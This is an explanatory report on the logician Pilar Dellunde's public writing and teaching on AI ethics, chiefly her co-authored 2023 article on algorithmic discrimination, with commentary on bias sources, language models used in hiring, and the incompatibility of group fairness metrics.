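# Pilar Dellunde's public writing and talks on AI ethics in Catalan and Spanish

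## Pilar Dellunde and her public work on AI

Pilar Dellunde is professor of logic in the philosophy department of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). She trained in mathematical logic and still publishes in it. Since the late 2010s she has also written and taught about the ethics of artificial intelligence in Catalan and Spanish. She covers how automated systems come to discriminate, how much human choice goes into a decision that a computer seems to make, and whether people can understand the reasons for a result.

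Her traceable public record on these subjects consists of two co-authored articles and the guide to an undergraduate course she taught for several years. Her Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona profile lists papers, projects and theses but no talks, interviews or opinion pieces, so an account of her public views has to rest on written texts.

### From model theory to AI

Dellunde earned her first degree at the Universitat de Barcelona in 1988 and her doctorate there in 1996, under the logician Ramon Jansana. Her thesis, *Contributions to the Model Theory of Equality-free Logic*, is in model theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how sentences in a formal language relate to the structures that make them true. For example, the sentence "For every number there is a larger one" is true of the whole numbers but false of the numbers from one to ten.

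Equality-free logic is the usual formal language without the equals sign. Logicians use that sign to state that exactly two things have some property: x has it, y has it, x does not equal y, and anything that has it equals x or y. They can't state this in equality-free logic, because the language has no way to distinguish an object from a perfect duplicate of it.

None of that concerns computers or ethics, but her later work in logic is closer to AI. The author note in Dellunde, Pujol and Vitrià (2023), *Cerrando una brecha*, lists her research areas as fuzzy logic, computational argumentation and ethics in the design of AI systems. Researchers in computational argumentation represent arguments in a form a program can handle, record which arguments attack which, and compute which ones survive. For example, an alibi defeats a prosecutor's case, but if evidence shows that the alibi witness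 was abroad that week, the alibi fails and the prosecutor's case stands again. In 2021 Dellunde published a preliminary report with Lluís Godo and Amanda Vidal that adds conditional probability to this kind of reasoning.

An outreach article from the same year lists her affiliations as UAB, the Barcelona Graduate School of Mathematics and the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) of Spain's national research council, the CSIC.

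The earliest ethics work on her UAB profile dates from 2018, when she became principal investigator of AppPhil, a three-year project on designing social network apps around values. She later worked on robots in nursing homes and on AI for people with Down syndrome. She also continued to work on logic. From 2021 to April 2026 she was a principal investigator of MOSAIC, a European project on modal logics, which are logics for reasoning about different ways of being true, such as necessarily or only possibly. The MaRDI portal, a German data service for mathematical research, lists two papers by her from 2023 on fuzzy formulas. MOSAIC also partly funded the 2023 article on discrimination.

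### Fitted systems, written rules and degrees of truth

Her public texts draw on machine learning, formal logic and fuzzy logic. A bank that wants a computer to sort loan applications can illustrate all three.

Machine learning means building a predictive system by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A bank might collect records of 50,000 old loans, each listing the applicant's income, debts and age, and whether the loan was repaid. A program starts with arbitrary numerical weights for income, debts and age, uses them to predict the outcome of each loan, measures how far off it was and adjusts the weights. It repeats this until its predictions fit the records well, and the bank's staff then run it on new applicants. If the system is large, people can't easily work out a lending rule from its weights.

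Formal logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises because of their form. Suppose the staff write a rule that every applicant who earns more than 30,000 euros and has no unpaid debts gets a loan. Marta earns 35,000 and has no unpaid debts, so she gets a loan. Anyone who doubts the result can check the premises and the reasoning, which would be just as valid if the rule were about library cards. However, somebody has to write the rule, and it has a strict cutoff, so an applicant who earns exactly 30,000 euros doesn't get a loan.

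Fuzzy logic softens the edge. In classical logic a statement is either true or false, while in fuzzy logic it can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. "Marta's income is high" might be true to degree 0.7, and "Marta's debts are low" to degree 0.6. Logicians then need a way to compute the degree of the two statements joined by "and". One common choice takes the smaller number:

min(0.7, 0.6) = 0.6

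Another, which goes back to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds the degrees and subtracts one, with zero as the floor:

max(0, 0.7 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3

If the bank lends whenever the result is above 0.5, Marta gets her loan under the first definition but not under the second, so even a system made entirely of readable rules contains choices that somebody had to make. The 0.7 is a degree of truth, not a 70 per cent chance that Marta's income is high. The bank knows her income to the cent, but the word "high" has no sharp boundary.

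### Two articles, seven authors' signatures

On 15 March 2021, Oriol Roca-Martín, Vicent Costa, Dellunde and Zoe Falomir published *Perspectives innovadores en el disseny d'algoritmes intel·ligents* in UAB Divulga, where the university presents its research to general readers. The Catalan article is about ℓ-SHE, a program that uses logical rules to classify paintings by style and explains its answers. The article also appeared that year in Spanish, as *Perspectivas innovadoras en el diseño de algoritmos inteligentes*, and in English, as *Innovative perspectives in the design of intelligent artwork classification algorithms*.

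The article is short and mostly plain, but readers new to Horn clauses (roughly, if-then rules with a single conclusion) will not learn much from its explanation of one as a formula in "a propositional language expanded with rational constants". Roca-Martín and colleagues object that machine-learning programs often work with units and operations that no designer defined in advance, so people cannot trace why a program gave a particular result. They also object that these programs need large databases that take a lot of preparation. They accept a somewhat lower success rate in exchange for results that people can follow.

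This text is only indirectly about ethics. A program that mistakes a Baroque painting for an Impressionist one does little harm, and the authors write about "human-machine integration" rather than rights or fairness. The text belongs in this report because it deals with understanding why a system gave its answer, which matters much more when the answer concerns a person.

The article is also weak evidence of Dellunde's own views. Roca-Martín is listed first, and the contact address is Costa's. Costa, Dellunde and Falomir together wrote the research paper behind it, which they published online in the *Logic Journal of the IGPL* in November 2019. It is safest to say that she put her name to the position along with the others.

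Her other article, on discrimination by AI systems, appeared in Spanish in the last 2023 issue of *Daimon*, a philosophy journal of the Universidad de Murcia (pp. 63–80). Dellunde, a philosopher, wrote it with two computer scientists, Oriol Pujol and Jordi Vitrià, both professors in the mathematics and computer science department of the Universitat de Barcelona. The three declare that they took part equally in the whole process and that their names are in alphabetical order, so readers cannot assume that Dellunde wrote the philosophical sections and the other two the technical ones.

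Dellunde and her two co-authors wrote for both philosophers and computer scientists, and criticised both. Their introduction starts from "dataism", the historian Yuval Noah Harari's name for the view that the universe consists of flows of data and that anything is worth what it contributes to processing them. They object that philosophers who discuss dataism pay little attention to the algorithms themselves or to the people who intervene in the decisions. They also think computer scientists misunderstand what definitions are for in the humanities when they keep asking colleagues in those fields for one precise and universal enough to program. They then propose a definition of discrimination that leaves open whether it is wrong, trace how discrimination gets into an AI system, and examine the formulas meant to measure it.

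In 2023, Dellunde and her co-authors doubted that any single formalisation could capture discrimination. This resembles the theme of her 1996 doctoral thesis, which studied what a formal language can no longer express once it loses one sign. The resemblance deserves little weight, since two computer scientists shared the doubt as co-authors.

The counters on the journal's page for *Cerrando una brecha* show 718 for the abstract, 688 for the PDF and 192 for the web version. Its references range from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* to recent conference papers on algorithmic fairness. The paper is for specialists in two fields, and probably few people outside them have come across it.

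### The course and its questions

Dellunde had taught many of these subjects some years earlier. UAB offers third- and fourth-year philosophy students an optional six-credit course on the philosophy of artificial intelligence and publishes a guide to it every year. She is the only teacher listed in the oldest edition found, *Filosofia de la intel·ligència artificial* (2019), in the 2020 edition, and in the Spanish *Filosofía de la inteligencia artificial* (2023).

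The guide opens with the questions of whether a machine can create, think or have emotions. It then describes AI as already present in everyday life and, in the words of the university's English version, *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), "in science, in art, and unfortunately also in war". It also raises the questions of what philosophers should ask about all this and whether the new kinds of knowledge call for alternative logics. The course is to cover the ethical limits on applying AI and the possibility of a general artificial intelligence. Its premise is that people and artificial agents are coming to live together in communities with norms unlike any before, and that such a society needs "all the intelligence of the humanities". The guide ends with an invitation to help create "these alphabets of the future".

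The course guides are unsigned, so Dellunde may not have written the opening. She probably did, because it stayed nearly the same through the editions in which she was the contact teacher and was gone once a colleague had taken over. The remark on war expresses regret in a single adverb, and the syllabuses of 2019, 2022 and 2023 have no unit on weapons or military uses. This is little evidence for citing her as a critic of military AI.

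The syllabus changed a good deal in those years. In the 2019 guide, knowledge representation, which means putting knowledge into a form that a program can reason with, took up 50 of the 150 hours of work. Students studied logics of necessity (modal), time (temporal), knowledge (epistemic), obligation (deontic) and degree (fuzzy). The course already covered algorithmic bias, in the same unit as deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Two tests made up 80 per cent of the mark, and the rest came from a workshop in which students did philosophy through science fiction. The reading list included a novel, Carme Torras's *Mutació sentimental*, whose English edition comes with teaching material on ethics and social robotics.

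The 2022 course, which Dellunde taught with Vicent Costa, her co-author on the painting program, had a different balance from the one three years earlier. In that year's guide, the basics of AI and knowledge representation together get 30 hours, applied philosophy gets 40 and the creativity workshop gets 40. The contents no longer list logics, although the logic textbooks are still on the reading list and the question about alternative logics is still at the top. Instead, they list the ethical, social and epistemological challenges of machine learning, the gender perspective in AI, explainability (whether people can get intelligible reasons for a system's output) and robot ethics. The robot ethics topic has the subtitle "Sex with robots?", which is gone from the following year's guide. For a third of the mark, students chose a piece of applied philosophy, and the suggestions included organising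 a round table, drafting an ethical code and writing an academic article.

That course ran in the autumn of 2022, and *Daimon* received the article on discrimination the following March. Dellunde's teaching and writing were evidently developing in the same direction, whichever influenced the other. In the 2023 guide Dellunde, again on her own, replaced the three-part assessment with weekly exercises: case studies, group work on set challenges, and a workshop with science fiction, philosophical texts and role-playing games. Each student's mark was the average of their eight best exercises.

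Others have since taken over the course. *Filosofia de la Intel·ligència Artificial* (2025) lists Jordi Vallverdú as the contact teacher and has a new opening text and a module on language models. Students write an essay with ChatGPT and attach the full exchange as an appendix. *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists David Casacuberta as the contact and Oscar Castro Garcia as teaching staff. Vallverdú and Casacuberta had both been investigators on Dellunde's AppPhil project.

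## What counts as discrimination and how it enters an AI system

Dellunde and colleagues start by disputing the claim, made by governments, companies and sometimes philosophers, that algorithms are objective and can therefore be trusted. The three co-authors take scientific objectivity to mean faithfulness to the facts, freedom from values and independence from bias, and they hold that no AI system built from data meets that standard. People build such a system for a purpose, using the data they can get, and those data fit some populations better than others. Machine-learning researchers acknowledge this with terms such as "domain adaptation", which means adjusting a model trained in one setting so that it works in another. This adjustment would be unnecessary if models were valid everywhere.

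They do grant algorithms one advantage. A tired recruiter may reject an application in the evening that she would have accepted in the morning. They write that an algorithm behaves deterministically, meaning that the same input gives the same output. This is a fair description of the predictive models they had in mind in 2023, but a poor one of the language models that researchers have since tested as recruiters.

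### A definition that leaves open whether discrimination is wrong

The article takes its definition from *Born Free and Equal?*, a 2014 book by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a philosopher at Aarhus University. Suppose an employer rejects Yolanda and hires Zacarías. This is group discrimination against Yolanda if and only if five conditions hold:

1. Yolanda has some property that Zacarías lacks, or the employer believes so.
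2. The employer treats Yolanda worse than Zacarías.
3. The employer does so because of that real or supposed property.
4. The property is membership of a socially salient group, one whose perceived membership matters in social dealings across many contexts, and Zacarías is outside it.
5. Acts of this kind are common and leave members of the group worse off than others, or would do so if they were common, or the employer acts from hostility to the group or from a belief that its members are inferior or should keep apart.

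Lippert-Rasmussen adds a sixth condition for statistical discrimination. The employer must act because they believe that group membership is statistically relevant, meaning that it changes the probability of some other characteristic, such as asking for paternity leave. The statistics may be correct, and the employer need not look down on anyone. For example, a tax office that watches the rich more closely to prevent evasion also discriminates statistically.

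Dellunde and colleagues chose this list because nothing in it makes discrimination wrong by definition. As an example of discrimination that isn't unjust, they give proportional taxation, which puts people with more money at a disadvantage. At a flat rate of 20 per cent, someone who earns 100,000 euros pays 20,000 and someone who earns 20,000 pays 4,000, but both face the same rate. A progressive tax, whose rate rises with income, would be a better example, though one would still have to argue that high earners are a socially salient group.

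In their other, stronger example, a data-entry error records a man as a woman, and he suffers discrimination against women. The definition covers him because it depends on the property that the discriminator ascribes to the victim. This makes the definition well suited to automated systems, since the record is the only information a system has about a person.

They contrast this definition with Benjamin Eidelson's account in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). Eidelson holds that acts of discrimination are intrinsically wrong when and because they fail to show people the respect due to them as persons, who have equal worth and run their own lives. He also drops the requirement of a socially salient group, so discrimination can be based on any perceived difference between people. The three co-authors conclude that his approach requires a moralised definition.

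That conclusion is doubtful, because a claim about when discrimination is wrong leaves room for discrimination that is not wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry, Eidelson wants to keep the definition strictly separate from the question of wrongness. The entry calls Lippert-Rasmussen's definition "quasi-moralized" because he designed it so that whatever satisfies it is probably, though not certainly, wrong. This is largely because of the harm and hostility in the fifth condition.

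The group requirement is a better reason for the choice. An auditor of a hiring system has to know which applicants to compare, such as women and men, and "people who differ in any way" is too broad to use. The requirement also means that hiring on merit generally doesn't count as group discrimination.

Classifying a case before settling why it is wrong also has some merit. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) considers the three main explanations of why discrimination is wrong, which appeal to harm, disrespect and unequal social relations. He finds that they explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain some standard cases of direct discrimination.

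The article has a more serious gap, which it acknowledges: it leaves out indirect discrimination, although it describes this as very relevant and among the hardest kinds to detect in the design of AI systems. *Cinco formas de discriminación algorítmica* (Cervera and Obiol Anaya, 2025), a paper in the law journal InDret, describes a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then dropped. The tool had learned from ten years of the company's CVs to mark down graduates of two women's universities. Whether those applicants lost out because they were women depends on the meaning of "because", for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two readings. If it refers to the discriminator's motivating reasons, the answer is probably no, since the tool worked from the names of universities, but if it refers to what causally explains the bad treatment, the answer can be yes. Much of what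 goes wrong in trained systems counts as discrimination only on the causal reading, and the article does not choose between the two.

### The thermostat, the benefits program and the trained system

The definition repeatedly refers to what the discriminator believes, but a computer program does not obviously believe anything. Dellunde and colleagues address this using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of understanding a complex system. With the physical stance, people predict what it will do from the laws of nature, as when the wind carries off an umbrella. With the design stance, they assume it will do what it was designed to do, which works for chairs, clocks and word processors. With the intentional stance, they ascribe beliefs and goals to it and predict that it will act rationally on them. The article applies this last stance to people, companies, ant colonies, AI systems and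 thermostats.

A thermostat "wants" the office at 21 degrees and "believes" that it is at 19, so it turns on the heating. One can ask whether it discriminates against people who feel hot or cold outside the range it assumes to be normal, but little is gained by this, because each of its beliefs and goals translates unambiguously into a design decision. The range, for example, is something that somebody chose and that can be changed.

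The same goes for a program that applies written rules for granting social benefits. If its results look discriminatory, either people disagree about the value of the rules or the programmer made a mistake in coding them. The co-authors extend this to cars and aeroplanes, but not to an AI system built from data. The standards by which such a system judges people are implicit in the data and the training, so there is no written rule such as "prefer men" that someone could find and delete.

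The distinction is useful but less sharp than the article makes it. A bank could train a lending model with only four weights, and anyone could read its rule from them. A benefits program with thousands of interacting rules may surprise everyone who worked on it. The important difference is whether people can trace a result to a rule they can read and dispute. Training often prevents this, but not always. Cervera and Obiol Anaya want the study of algorithmic discrimination to cover every algorithm used for predictions or automated decisions, "intelligent" or not, which is a more natural boundary for a person whose benefits stop.

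The argument that no design choice explains the unfair result does not excuse an employer, because responsibility requires less than a full explanation. A dog's owner did not design its temperament but is still responsible for letting it off the lead in a playground. Likewise, the employer chose to use a trained system, could have tested its results on different groups and can switch it off. The article also lists companies as intentional systems, so the discriminator in its definition can be the firm as well as its software.

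When an AI system discriminates, it is harder to blame one person, because data collectors, developers, vendors and managers all contributed. Cervera and Obiol Anaya warn that the apparent neutrality of automated decisions disperses responsibility in this way. But they hold that whoever deploys a system remains responsible, even without having acted directly on the result, and must maintain, update and audit it. Vendors may also be held responsible. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether those claims are true.

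Dellunde and colleagues also ask whether to use an AI system at all. The goal must be legitimate in itself. Whether it is legitimate to pursue that goal with AI then depends on how accurate the predictions are, what discriminatory effects they may have, how well the system serves the goal and, in some cases, how transparent the system is. They add that, as a matter of prudence, AI should be used only when there is no workable solution with classical algorithms.

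This last condition is the most demanding, and it would rule out many systems that only save people from writing down criteria. But they don't explain what makes a classical solution "workable", and a vendor can always claim that the trained system is a little more accurate. Written rules can discriminate too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who hires only people with a high school diploma where fewer Black than white people have finished high school. Everyone can at least see such a rule and argue about it.

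### One hiring system from goal to use

The article uses "bias" to mean any potential cause of discrimination in the making or use of an AI system, and describes such causes at every stage. For example, an imaginary supermarket chain wants software to shortlist applicants for store manager. Its goal is legitimate, and it has tried written criteria, but they didn't separate good applicants from bad ones.

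The chain first collects its records of past managers. If only a handful were over 50, the system can learn little about older applicants, which is representation bias. To measure how good each manager was, the chain uses ratings by regional supervisors. If supervisors rate assertive men generously, the ratings don't accurately measure how good the managers were, which is measurement bias.

Structural bias is harder to remove because it can be present even when every record is correct, so more careful record-keeping would not help. If the chain unfairly promoted few women for twenty years, its data would accurately reflect that, and a system trained on the data would learn the result of an unfair practice.

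Next, the developers have to turn "find good managers" into something a program can optimise, such as predicting who will stay for at least two years. This training objective is only loosely related to the real goal, and the difference can hurt a group. Some excellent managers leave early to look after a child or a parent, and in many places most of those who do are women.

The learning algorithm then adds assumptions of its own, called its inductive bias. Without them, it could not generalise from old applicants to new ones. A simple model that subtracts a fixed number of points for a gap in employment treats every gap the same, whether the applicant was ill, in prison or at home with twins. Dellunde and colleagues consider this bias subtler than the kinds that come from data. They add that learning algorithms usually come from general-purpose software libraries, which the developers can't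 always inspect.

Deployment bias occurs when people use or interpret a system in a way that does not suit it, often without its developers knowing. Suppose the finished system works tolerably well, but a year later the head office uses its scores to decide which existing managers to dismiss. The article's own example is a court that decides the length of a sentence using a model built to estimate whether someone will commit another crime.

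Finally, the system may influence the data it is later retrained on. The chain sees how the people it hired performed but learns nothing about the people it turned away, so retraining can entrench the original preferences. Cervera and Obiol Anaya give the example of an algorithm BMW was developing to pick employees for leadership training. The training improves the chances of those picked, so their later success seems to confirm the choice. Since men have held most of the leading posts in the car industry, this loop could widen the gap between men and women.

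Cervera and Obiol Anaya list five forms of discrimination: biased correlations, proxies, algorithmic groups, mismatch and negative feedback loops. Their "biased correlations" largely overlap with the data problems above, and both papers include feedback. They use "mismatch" for cases where a fixed model is applied to a population it was not trained for. They imagine a drowsy-driver detector that looks for half-closed eyes and raises false alarms when people of East Asian origin move to the area. Dellunde and colleagues mention such shifts, along with domain adaptation, in their introduction but do not list them separately.

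The larger difference concerns proxies, features that stand in for a protected one, as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity in a segregated city. Cervera and Obiol Anaya give them a whole section, whereas the list in the *Daimon* article has no entry for them. A developer who used only that list might delete the "sex" column and think the problem solved. But the list follows the order in which people build a system, so it shows them what to check for at each stage.

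### Profiled groups and the number of lifts

Algorithmic groups, discussed near the end of the article, complicate the definition at its start. Companies create these groups by profiling people, and the groups don't correspond to any that the law protects. Cervera and Obiol Anaya mention groupings by scrolling speed, mouse movements and cat ownership. They also cite a 2019 complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, which alleged that HireVue, a video-interview company, based 29 per cent of a candidate's score on facial movements.

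People who scroll slowly are not a socially salient group. They don't recognise one another, and neither landlords nor teachers treat them differently. By the fourth condition of Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, an employer who rejects them all does not commit group discrimination. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, argues that anti-discrimination law should still protect such groups, because membership works in practice like a trait that nobody can change. She traces this to five sources, including opacity and instability. Another is the lack of a social concept for the group, which is also why these people fall outside Lippert-Rasmussen's definition.

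Dellunde and colleagues cite Wachter and say that this possible source of hidden discrimination needs clarifying, but they don't return to their definition. They could keep it and say that rejecting slow scrollers is a different wrong, perhaps unfairness or foolishness. Or they could loosen the fourth condition, but the definition would then lose the clear line that made it attractive. The first option seems better as long as each profile affects people in only one area of life. If the same profile were used for job applications, loans and housing, it would matter across many contexts, and the group would come close to being salient even if its members never learned that it existed.

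The other problem is arbitrary features. In a loan decision, the applicant's salary is a legitimate feature and gender is a protected one. The number of lifts in the applicant's building seems to be neither. The co-authors ask when it is ethical to use such a feature and when it is never ethical, and leave both questions open.

It helps to ask why lifts would predict repayment. Perhaps buildings with several lifts are mostly in districts where many immigrants live, or wheelchair users avoid buildings with none. In that case the feature is a proxy for a salient group, like the postcode. If no such link turns up, the bank may just have found a pattern that predicts repayment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that arbitrariness alone does not make something discrimination, since an employer who chooses between applicants by tossing a coin does not discriminate. The applicant still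 has a complaint about the bank's reasons, because no one can sensibly respond to a refusal by moving to a building with another lift, but it is not a complaint about group discrimination.

### Language models as recruiters

A language model usually produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words and drawing one at random. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) attributes most of the variation in such models' answers to these random draws. Developers can set a parameter called temperature to zero, which is meant to stop the draw. Even then, accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent from run to run, according to a 2025 study by Atil and colleagues summarised in *PromptResponse* (2026). *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) sensibly argues that a change in outcome matters more than a change in wording.

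In hiring, an AI model can score the same CV differently each time. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had four models score 572 unchanged CVs for 11 jobs, seven times over. They averaged the scores and took the top five candidates for each job as the reference shortlist. In an average run, 18.3 per cent of these candidates fell out of the top five with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and 29.6 per cent with its GPT-6 Luna. Some of this came from ties, because both models scored on a coarse scale. Even so, these applicants' places depended on which run the employer happened to use, an inconsistency similar to that of a tired recruiter.

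Determinism is worth little by itself. Laya, one of the four systems, returns probabilities over fixed answers instead of writing text, and it gave the same inputs exactly the same scores every time. But it was barely better than chance at telling suitable applicants from unsuitable ones, and it treated nearly identical CVs differently. When the researchers added a single line to a CV, with a name or a detail such as sex or ethnicity, between 11.8 and 23.5 per cent of shortlisted candidates dropped off Laya's list.

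Random variation also makes discrimination harder to detect. Ul Haq and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of sex, ethnicity or origin on the two OpenAI models' scores or rankings. But with GPT-6.1 Sol, adding such details removed fewer candidates from the shortlist than running the model again, so random variation could hide a small bias. This makes the "because" in the third condition harder to establish. If a rejected woman resubmits her CV under a man's name and gets an interview, she learns very little about whether her sex was the reason, since the second run might have gone differently under her own name.

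Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applications each, identical except for names typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the White names by 2.12 percentage points. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured the White names, and several favoured the Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Tests for sex showed a similar reversal. The researchers suggest that developers' later training caused the shift, but they did not test this. They also call decisions at temperature zero deterministic, which is too confident given Atil's results, although random noise should largely average out over so many pairs. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition can cover a gap in either direction, because the group must be salient but need not be disadvantaged.

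With language models, bias can also enter through the wording of a job advertisement. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), advertisements written in assertive language lowered six models' scores for female candidates, and cooperative language partly undid the effect. Most of the effect depended on explicit demographic labels, so it may be weaker for CVs without them. The 2023 list has no obvious place for this kind of bias, because a manager who asks for a "driven leader" is not misusing the software in the sense of deployment bias.

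## Fairness measures, predictions and human decisions

A biased score harms an applicant only when somebody acts on it. Dellunde and colleagues criticize technical papers for often treating prediction and decision as the same thing. A predictive system estimates how likely an outcome is. To decide what to do, someone must also judge how good or bad each outcome would be after each possible action. Decision theorists put these values, which a prediction cannot supply, in a table called a decision matrix.

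### What a missed case costs

The co-authors illustrate this with a system that predicts a serious infectious disease. A false negative means that a patient who has the disease goes untreated and may infect others, while a false positive means that a healthy patient goes for more tests. They would accept more false positives to bring the false negatives close to zero, because further tests or a second predictive system can check the patients flagged.

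They give no numbers, but it is easy to add some. Suppose a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and correct results cost nothing. If a patient has the disease with probability p, clearing her has an expected cost of 50p, and testing her further has an expected cost of 1 − p. Further tests are the better choice when

50p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/51, or about 2%

Clearing a patient with a 10 per cent probability of disease has an expected cost of 5, against 0.9 for the tests. A program that reports the more likely answer would still clear her, because she is probably healthy. With a cutoff of 1/51, the hospital accepts up to 50 false alarms for each case it finds. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) does the same calculation for a treatment with a cutoff of 0.1, which accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments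 for each necessary one. Both calculations assume that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 10 per cent of all patients given a 10 per cent probability have the disease.

A cutoff of 50 per cent is right only if the two errors are equally bad, and in criminal justice they usually aren't. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly rating someone high-risk. By the same arithmetic, the cutoff could be anything from 28 per cent down to about 6 per cent. Two courts with different cutoffs could agree that a defendant has a 15 per cent chance of reoffending and still treat him differently. The two errors also harm different people. A false alarm at the hospital means a blood test, but in court it can mean a longer sentence for someone who would not have reoffended.

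Dellunde and colleagues state that a prediction does not settle these values, and that people overlook the later steps when they treat the algorithm as the whole decision. They don't say who should set the values or who is responsible for them. Their argument does imply that a hospital that leaves the cutoff at 50 per cent has assigned a value to a missed case, even if nobody there discussed it, and can't say that the computer decided. It also implies that checking results one at a time is not enough, because a doctor may find that the software followed its rule every time without noticing that the rule is bad.

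They warn that even an accurate prediction can be a poor basis for action if the aim is to change the outcome. For example, a clinic that can phone only ten patients might call the ten most likely to miss their appointments. Some of them will stay away even if called, and calling patients who merely forget would do more good. The co-authors think the best approach is causal inference, which estimates what an action would change, but they add that nobody has yet shown it to be workable on a large scale.

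### Three ways to compare two groups

Researchers have proposed many fairness metrics, formulas that compare how a system treats different groups or individuals. The co-authors discuss three that compare groups, with the example of a hiring system suspected of sex bias. T = 1 means that an applicant is actually qualified, O = 1 means that the system selects the applicant, and P is the applicant's group, a or b.

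Demographic parity requires the system to select the same share of each group:

p(O=1 | P=a) = p(O=1 | P=b)

Predictive parity requires that the same share of those selected from each group be qualified. This share is called precision:

p(T=1 | O=1, P=a) = p(T=1 | O=1, P=b)

Equal opportunity requires the system to select the same share of the qualified people in each group:

p(O=1 | T=1, P=a) = p(O=1 | T=1, P=b)

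Suppose groups a and b each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified in group a and 20 in group b. The base rates, meaning the shares of applicants who are qualified, are 50 and 20 per cent. The table shows three possible results, with the figure for group a first.

| Selected | Qualified among those selected | Selection rate | Precision | Share of the qualified selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
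| 50 and 20 | 40 and 16 | 50% and 20% | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% |
| 20 and 20 | 16 and 16 | 20% and 20% | 80% and 80% | 32% and 80% |
| 50 and 50 | 40 and 16 | 50% and 50% | 80% and 32% | 80% and 80% |

Each row satisfies two metrics and fails one, and no system could satisfy all three here. The share of a group that is both qualified and selected equals the base rate times the share of the qualified who are selected. It also equals the selection rate times precision. So if precision and the share of the qualified who are selected are equal across the groups, the selection rates must differ in the same proportion as the base rates, unless the base rates are equal or the system selects nobody who is qualified.

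Dellunde and colleagues call the three definitions "mutuamente excluyentes" (mutually exclusive) and explain that they cannot all be met at once. This is true when base rates differ, but the phrase suggests that no two of them are compatible, and the table shows that any two can be met together. The phrase better fits the stricter versions of the metrics, which the co-authors also mention. Strict predictive parity, for example, also requires rejected applicants to be equally likely to be qualified in both groups. The second row fails this requirement because 34 of the 80 people rejected from group a are qualified, compared with 4 of the 80 from group b. Weerts and colleagues note that even pairs of the stricter metrics conflict when base rates differ, except in special cases such as a system that never makes a mistake.

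The source that the co-authors cite for the conflict proves something slightly different. Chouldechova sets demographic parity aside as hard to justify for predicting crime, and compares predictive parity with equal rates of both kinds of error. Her equation is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR is the false-positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the precision and FNR the false-negative rate. In the first row of the table this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group a and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group b. An unqualified applicant from group a is thus four times as likely to get a job by mistake.

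Such a mistake does harm when the system hands out penalties. ProPublica reporters found that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, gave high-risk ratings to Black defendants who did not reoffend nearly twice as often as to white defendants who did not. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data Chouldechova used, on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false-negative rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which widened the gap.

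The co-authors conclude that fairness is not an optimisation problem with a single solution, so people must choose a metric deliberately for each use. They recommend demographic parity when the aim is to reverse structural bias, and the other two when one assumes there is none. This is sensible advice, but it depends heavily on that assumption. In the table, somebody had to decide who counts as "qualified". If a supervisor who rates men generously made that decision, a system can satisfy equal opportunity perfectly and still reproduce the favouritism.

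### Direct and indirect discrimination

Dellunde and colleagues associate demographic parity with direct discrimination, and predictive parity and equal opportunity with indirect discrimination. But demographic parity should be associated with indirect discrimination.

In EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected characteristic such as sex. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Weerts and colleagues give the example of the *Kalliri* case, in which a police force required applicants to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule excluded far more women than men but did not mention sex, so the EU's Court of Justice treated it as a matter of indirect discrimination. Demographic parity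 would reveal the problem because it compares selection rates, regardless of how the employer reached them. An employer could therefore also achieve demographic parity by direct discrimination, for instance by adding points to every woman's score until the rates matched.

Technical writers also tend to make the opposite link. Some call demographic parity "disparate impact", the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, though Weerts and colleagues report that other scholars find this too simple. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) connect disparate impact with equality of outcomes. They connect disparate treatment, the American counterpart of direct discrimination, with the direct causal effect of group membership. The technical name for demographic parity, "independence", may have misled the co-authors, because it sounds like a decision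 made without looking at the person's group. Their link between equal opportunity and indirect discrimination is easier to defend, since Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to harsher penalties for one group.

The distinction matters because an employer can often justify indirect discrimination, while the law allows few exceptions for direct discrimination. No metric can determine whether a justification is good enough, or even how large a gap must be to require one. In *Seymour-Smith*, a case about compensation for dismissal, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women had worked long enough to qualify, and the Court did not think the women's percentage was considerably smaller. The co-authors' claim that anyone who uses these metrics to disprove disparate treatment can be shown to cause disparate impact is too strong, because a practice can fail a metric without breaking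 the law.

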